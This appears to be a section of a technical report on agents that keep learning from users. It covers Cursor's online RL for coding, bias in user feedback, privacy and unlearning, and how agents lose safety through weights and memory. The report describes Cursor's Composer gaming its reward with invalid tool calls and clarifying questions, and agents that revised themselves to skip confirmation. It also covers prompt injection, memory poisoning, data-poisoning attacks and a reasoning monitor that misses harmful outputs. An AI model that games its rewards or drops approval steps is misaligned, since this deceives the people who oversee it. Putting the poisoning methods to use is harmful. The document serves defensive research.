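The best evidence from real users comes from coding rather than computer use. The developers of the code editor Cursor have published several accounts of training on live interactions. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in December.

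The team first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

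$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and the team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. By these figures, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the main improvement was that they had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

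Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can run commands and edit many files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data is on-policy.

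The team compared versions in A/B tests. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. The team doesn't report the underlying rates or the margins of error.

Detecting such small effects takes many users. If 20% of sessions led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% reduction would lower that to about 19.4%. A developer would need about 33,000 sessions with each model to see this difference at two standard errors. A company whose 50 employees each ran ten sessions a day would need more than four months to collect both sets.

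Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, the team discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid the penalty for failing a task by making an invalid call. If success earned 1 and failure −1, an invalid call would be the better choice on any task with a success rate below 50%. The model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and the team responded by counting them as failures. In another case, the model avoided penalties for bad edits by asking clarifying questions. The team noticed it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

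Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating of this kind is easier to catch in live training than on a benchmark, because users who need to get work done will object. That is true of exploits users can see. A programmer notices when the agent stops editing, but an unnoticed error stays in the code, so a measure of lasting edits counts it as a success.

For a later model, Cursor used a method much like OpenClaw-RL's corrections. In an example from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. The system inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools, then trains the model to respond without the hint as it does with it. Cursor doesn't say that any of these hints came from users.

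Coding is well suited to learning from users because a programmer can see each edit and undo it with version control, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, the Composer team expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. There seems to be no comparable public account of training an agent that works through the screen. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that the company trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations, but it is much less specific.

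### Why users' reactions are biased

GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. A computer-use agent that asks for permission before each step could have a similar problem, because users may click Approve out of habit.

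Silence is harder to interpret, because the user may be satisfied, may have given up and done the task by hand, or may not have found the mistake yet. The judge in OpenClaw-RL counts the user moving on to something else as a success. If the user closes the program instead, there is no next message to score.

The judge's instructions list "do it again" as a sign of failure, but a user may say this because the agent handled the February invoices well and the March ones are next. The judge also has to treat every request for a change as negative feedback, so if a user asks for a blue slide and then decides that green would look better, the agent gets a penalty for doing what the user asked.

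Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks. Users complain about 10 of the 20 failures, ask for changes after 8 of the 80 successes, and give no feedback on the rest.

| What the user does | After a real success | After a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on, so the judge gives +1 | 72 | 10 |
| Asks for a change, so the judge gives −1 | 8 | 10 |

About 12% of the rewarded attempts were failures, and 44% of the penalised ones were successes. These errors come from the users' behaviour, so the judge could make them even if it interpreted every message correctly.

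Users also complain about some kinds of mistakes more than others. If they complain about 90% of formatting mistakes but only 10% of wrong figures, training will do far more to remove the formatting mistakes. Complaints will then fall faster than mistakes, and the agent will seem to improve more than it has.

The sessions may also come from an unrepresentative group. If 5% of users account for half of the sessions, half of the training signal will reflect their software and habits. A developer could get a less biased measure by asking a random sample of users, a few days after a task, whether the result was right. This would yield far fewer labels, and some people wouldn't answer, but the labels would no longer depend on who chooses to complain.

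### One shared model or one for each user

A shared model learns from everyone's sessions, so it can pick up common skills quickly. It could satisfy all three simulated users in OpenClaw-RL because they asked for different kinds of work, and it could tell from the request which style to use. If two students had sent the same opening message but wanted opposite styles, the model could not have told them apart. When 70% of users prefer short answers and the model can't identify them from their requests, it earns the most reward by giving everyone short answers, so the other 30% always get the wrong style.

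Training a separate model for each user avoids this conflict, but each model has much less data to learn from. It is also expensive. Wang, Chen and colleagues used eight GPUs to train, serve and judge their 4-billion-parameter agent. A small LoRA adapter for each user would save storage, but the developer would still have to train and test every adapter.

Developers can also train a model for a group of users. The Composer team is exploring versions for particular organisations, whose employees share a codebase and its conventions. This approach may also work for a company's private software, since colleagues use the same screens, but the company would need enough sessions to tell real improvements from noise.

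Another option is to share the weights across users and keep personal details in memory. *ClawGUI* stores facts such as contact names, favourite apps and habits, and adds the most relevant ones to the agent's input. This division seems sensible for most users, because the steps for exporting a spreadsheet are the same for everyone who has the program, and a preferred date format fits in a one-line note.

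### Who may train on recordings of a screen

A screen recording reveals more than a typed conversation. While an agent looks for an invoice, the screen may show a bank balance, a medical appointment or messages from people who don't know an agent is present. Agents that run all the time increase this exposure. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes personal agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects.

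*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. OpenAI does so for individual ChatGPT users, and opting out protects only new conversations. For screenshots from ChatGPT agent, however, OpenAI tells Plus and Pro subscribers that it uses their data to improve its models "if you've opted in", which is hard to reconcile with a default that users have to switch off. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company's browser has a separate setting for training on the pages a user visits.

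By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business, enterprise and education plans, including what the agent sees during a session. This protects confidential work, but it also means the agent learns little about specialised business software, for which public practice material is scarcest.

Cursor's main control is Privacy Mode. When it is on, neither Cursor nor its model providers may train on the user's code, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. When it is off, Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions, under the terms reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026).

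The rules are less clear for Grok Bot, a personal agent that can create files on a cloud computer. Cursor describes it as a separate product with "its own data flows", but according to a reply to yu-iskw in the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, Privacy Mode does apply. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* is about an internal inquiry related to Grok Bot's development. An inquiry alone doesn't establish that any data was misused.

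In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't override. It sets stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health data. These protections also cover other people whose details appear on the screen, so a user who agrees to training on their own messages can't consent for a client whose email is open during the session.

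### Removing one person's data from a trained model

The regulation also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Deleting the recordings is relatively simple. When a user deletes a ChatGPT agent conversation, OpenAI removes its screenshots within 90 days. But if the company has already trained a model on the screenshots, deleting them doesn't undo their effect on the model's weights.

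In simplified form, the weights after $n$ updates are

$$\theta_n = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\theta_{i-1})$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from the $i$-th batch of sessions and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose one user's session was in batch 5. Subtracting its contribution from the final weights wouldn't produce the model that would have existed without it, because every later gradient depends on weights that batch 5 had already changed.

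To remove a session's influence exactly, developers would have to go back to the checkpoint before that session and repeat the later training without it. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a deletion request that arrives after 30 days could require repeating 144 updates. Even then, the later sessions would contain users' reactions to models that had learned from the deleted data. Approximate "unlearning" methods try to remove the data's influence without retraining, but it is hard to prove that none of it remains.

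A company that restarts each training round from a fixed checkpoint, as Qwen-CUA's developers do, can leave one person's recordings out of the next model's training data, but only if it keeps everyone else's. *ClawGUI* suggests training on users' own devices so that no company has to collect the recordings, but notes that researchers have not yet established rigorous privacy guarantees for such agents.

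Deleting a user's separate adapter removes what the agent learned from their sessions only if the company never trained the shared model on those sessions. In that case, other users don't benefit from them.

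## How continued learning can make an agent less safe, and the checks against it

Ordinary practice at finishing tasks can make an agent less safe, even if every user has agreed to the training and nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

Suppose an agent practises paying invoices in a sandbox and at first asks for confirmation in half of its attempts. Nobody is there to answer, so some of the attempts that ask run out of steps. In this made-up example, 60% of the attempts that ask succeed, compared with 80% of those that don't. If each new model perfectly imitates the previous model's successful traces, the share of attempts that ask falls to 43% after one round and 19% after five. The verifier makes no mistakes and the agent exploits no flaw in the reward, but the practice tasks don't include a payment that a user would have wanted to stop.

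Similarly, training an agent on completed tasks can weaken its tendency to refuse, because the data contains thousands of examples of acting and none of declining. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on agent tasks made models more likely to carry out harmful requests and less likely to refuse them.

### Safety lost through the weights

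*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer-use agent became less safe after continued learning. The agent, SEAgent, had learned unfamiliar software by practising on tasks that a model wrote. On the safety benchmark RiOSWorld, it completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before the practice and 55.3% afterwards. The original agent refused to put a frightening picture into a video to scare viewers on social media, but the trained agent went ahead. The trained agent also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

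Part of the increase may reflect skill. Practice had roughly tripled SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. But according to a GPT-4o judge, the agent also set out to do unsafe things more often in most risk categories, which greater skill doesn't explain.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists SEAgent as the only screen-based case among the reports of declining safety it reviews, so the direct evidence for computer use comes from one small agent. There are more results for text and code. Shao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had trained on problems it wrote for itself, and its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. They also tracked the safety of two models over 200 training steps and saw it decline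 gradually.

A short round of safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss. One model's rate of safe answers had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the extra training raised it to 62.75%.

### Safety lost through memory

An agent can become less safe even if its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues also studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work (it is unrelated to SEAgent). After three rounds on ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised the rate to 66.9%.

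A single event can also make an agent less safe. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60, its safety score had fallen sharply. Each check used only ten test requests, so the timing of the drop is clearer than its size.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested two memory systems described earlier, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. The memories held only experience from harmless tasks. With Agent Workflow Memory, agents carried out harmful requests more often with all seven models and on all three benchmarks. On a test of browser agents, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

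Longer prompts alone can change how models behave, so the team ran a control with ReasoningBank. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the stored experience and 38% with neutral text of the same length, so the content of the notes was responsible for the difference. The notes were about how to complete tasks, and retrieving more of them made the agent less safe.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) put personal assistants under ordinary pressure to be faster or more thorough, and let them revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. Some responded to urgency by giving themselves general permission to skip confirmation. One wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller asked for it.

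Across all the candidate safety tests, the self-revising assistants failed 32.2% and the unchanged ones failed 24.3%. That difference is too large to be chance, though the search for failures probably makes it larger than it would be in everyday use. The paper also reports a wider gap, 43.9% against zero, on tests the researchers had searched for because they would separate the two groups.

### Content that other people plant

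Learned habits can also expose an agent to attackers. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had learned to do an extra lookup before acting. During the lookup it encountered hostile instructions, and it then made several unauthorised changes.

An attack of this kind ends with the session unless the agent learns, in which case it can carry the attack into later sessions in its memory or its weights. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes agents that read a false company policy in a document, save it as fact and follow it in a later session. In similar tests, *MemHarmBench* (2026) found that a planted rule could redirect an important decision while the rest of the task looked normal, so a user who checks only whether the task is finished would miss the change.

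Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed that planted content can also change an agent's weights through its training data. Hostile text on a web page misled the agent collecting training traces into taking a bad action, which then entered the training data. The agent trained on that data repeated the action when it saw similar text. Its success rate on ordinary tasks stayed high, and further RL on those tasks didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers tried several common safeguards, including screening the data, and none worked reliably.

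If an agent learns from users' reactions, hostile users can also attack it by praising bad actions, because the praise counts as a reward. The refund case shows that this may take little feedback when an agent learns through memory.

A small amount of bad data can affect a model even when it trains on far more good data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

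Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model instructed to answer in German write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the second model answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else.

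They suggest that contrast causes this. In the first dataset, the name always appears with the number task, so the model links the hidden trait to the task and answers other questions normally. The ordinary lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the likelier explanation.

The same effect appeared with harmful behaviour. Training on examples of cheating on a test led to misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the examples were used alone and 15.7% when they were mixed with clean ones. The increase appeared only when the model was given the special instruction from the training data, so an ordinary safety test would have missed it. Clarke and colleagues used language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a small image classifier, so it isn't known whether large agents behave the same way. If they do, a developer who tests each batch of traces separately could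 approve one that becomes harmful in the full mixture. Reading the examples might not reveal the problem either, since the number lists passed on a habit of answering in German even though they contained no German.

### Whether learning can make agents safer

Training an agent on its past failures can also teach it what to avoid. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) collected traces in which an agent had obeyed planted instructions, helped with a harmful request or refused a reasonable one. The same agent proposed several repairs for each failure. Verifiers scored the repairs for safety and usefulness, so that refusing everything would not count as a solution, and the agent trained on the best ones.

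After two rounds, a Qwen3-8B agent complied with 12.5% of harmful requests on new tasks, down from 71.9%. Attacks through planted instructions still succeeded 54.0% of the time, down from 81.2%, and the agent completed more of its tasks while under attack. Four other models improved by similar amounts. These agents used software tools rather than a screen.

The best evidence from computer use comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on different mixtures of traces. Some traces showed ordinary tasks, some showed an agent avoiding a hazard such as a phishing page and then finishing the task, and 81 showed refusals.

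| Training | Success on OSWorld | Attacks avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three kinds, then RL on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks did not make this agent less safe, but it wasn't very safe to begin with. Training on a small number of refusals made it much safer, and RL on ordinary tasks afterwards lowered its safety score by only two points. The score also counts an attack as avoided when the agent simply fails, but such failures can't explain most of the gain, because the agent's success on ordinary tasks held up.

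Learning therefore doesn't have to make an agent less safe. In the experiments where safety improved, researchers supplied examples of safe behaviour or a verifier that recognised harm, while in those where it declined, the agents mostly learned from completed tasks. Real use is more like the second case, because a successful attack often goes unnoticed, so the agent never learns to avoid it.

Memory makes it harder to balance safety and usefulness. When Zhao and colleagues stored refusals alongside other experience, the agents became safer but refused more harmless requests. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, the agent was right 93.1% of the time when it retrieved notes from successes and 64.7% when it retrieved notes from failures, though the second group of tasks may have been harder. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats as an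 open question whether an agent can stay safe while it improves without human input.

### Why a safety test goes out of date

If an agent passes 300 safety tests without a failure, its true failure rate on such tests is probably below 1%, but that result applies only to the version tested. If each weekly update had a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be about 65%.

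Slow drift is also easy to miss. Suppose an agent's rate of unsafe actions starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point a week. On a test with 500 tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is about one point, so no single week's change would stand out. After 20 weeks the rate would be 15%. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the first approved one as well as with the version before it.

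Even an unchanged agent can become unsafe when its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check a user's permission before acting. Some edited programs saved time by reusing an earlier answer instead of checking again, and these passed every test. After the researchers changed the rules so that permission could be withdrawn in another part of the system, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited became unsafe, while the original programs still worked correctly.

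In a second experiment, the system chose which program to run from an archive of earlier versions. When it relied on old test scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 cases, although a correct one was always available. When it reran the tests, its choice was safe on the original test suite in all 48 cases, but still unsafe on new tests in three. The experiment used small programs rather than model weights, but the same problem could arise for an agent that has learned to share files without checking who is in the group.

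Developers don't always know how long the effects of safety training last. Anthropic reports in *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it did not test whether its improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks.

### A release procedure

Shao and colleagues recommend testing an agent's changes before they go live, recording every change, and keeping a safe version to return to. A developer could combine these recommendations with the other findings in five steps.

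| Step | What it would catch | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold new traces and shared notes until they pass checks | A bad session that would otherwise change the agent at once | Older data and slower learning | Indirect, from the refund case of Shao and colleagues |
| Record where each trace and note came from | Other data from a source that proves hostile | Storage and record-keeping | Indirect, since screening failed for Boisvert and colleagues |
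| Test old skills and safety on held-out tasks | Forgetting, fewer refusals, too many refusals | Many extra attempts per release | Direct, from Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues |
| Release to a few users first | Common faults that the tests missed | Delay, and risk to those users | Some, from coding tools |
| Keep an earlier version and retest it | Nothing new, but it ends a failure quickly | Storage and repeated tests | Direct, but only for small programs, from Zhang and colleagues |

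Separating collection from training makes the training data less fresh. If a model were updated every five hours, as Cursor's coding agent is, holding traces for a week would leave the data more than 30 updates behind the model. Holding routine traces for less time than traces from unfamiliar sites would reduce the delay. A note that only one user's agent will read could also take effect sooner than a skill that thousands of agents share.

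A record of where each trace came from helps most after a problem is discovered. If a website turns out to be hostile, the developer can find every trace from it and every model version trained on those traces. Removing the site's influence from the weights still requires retraining from an earlier checkpoint, as it does when a user asks for their data to be deleted.

The held-out tests should cover the whole agent, including its memory and tools, because the agents in *SEABench* became less safe without any change to their weights. Given what Clarke and colleagues found, the tests should also be run after training on the full mixture of data. A useful set would pair harmful requests with similar harmless ones and include tasks where the agent ought to stop and ask. Running 500 tasks once per release would take 26,000 attempts a year with weekly releases, and about 876,000 with a release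 every five hours. A developer on the faster schedule would probably run a small test on every release and the full one less often. Neither test would reliably find a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular name or phrase.

A limited release exposes the agent to situations that the developer didn't think to test. It works best for frequent problems, such as the drop in edits that Cursor's team noticed. If a fault occurs once in 2,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has a 39% chance of including it and a trial of 6,000 has a 95% chance, but someone still has to notice the fault when it occurs.

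Zhang and colleagues found that when every proposed update failed its tests, a system that rejected them all kept running the faulty current program. Before an agent returns to an earlier version, that version also has to pass the current tests, and if no version passes, the agent should pause. With these precautions, the programs in the main experiment ended up fully correct and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests.

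Restoring an older model doesn't undo an email or payment the agent has already sent, so some protection has to work while the agent is running. Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a computer-use agent trained to refuse harmful tasks, with an interface that logs each action and lets the user stop the agent at any time. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs from agents that had revised their tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the flaw is inside the tool.

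Shao and colleagues also recommend requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. The software around the model can enforce this. In the invoice example, it could block the payment until the user approved it, even if the agent had stopped asking.
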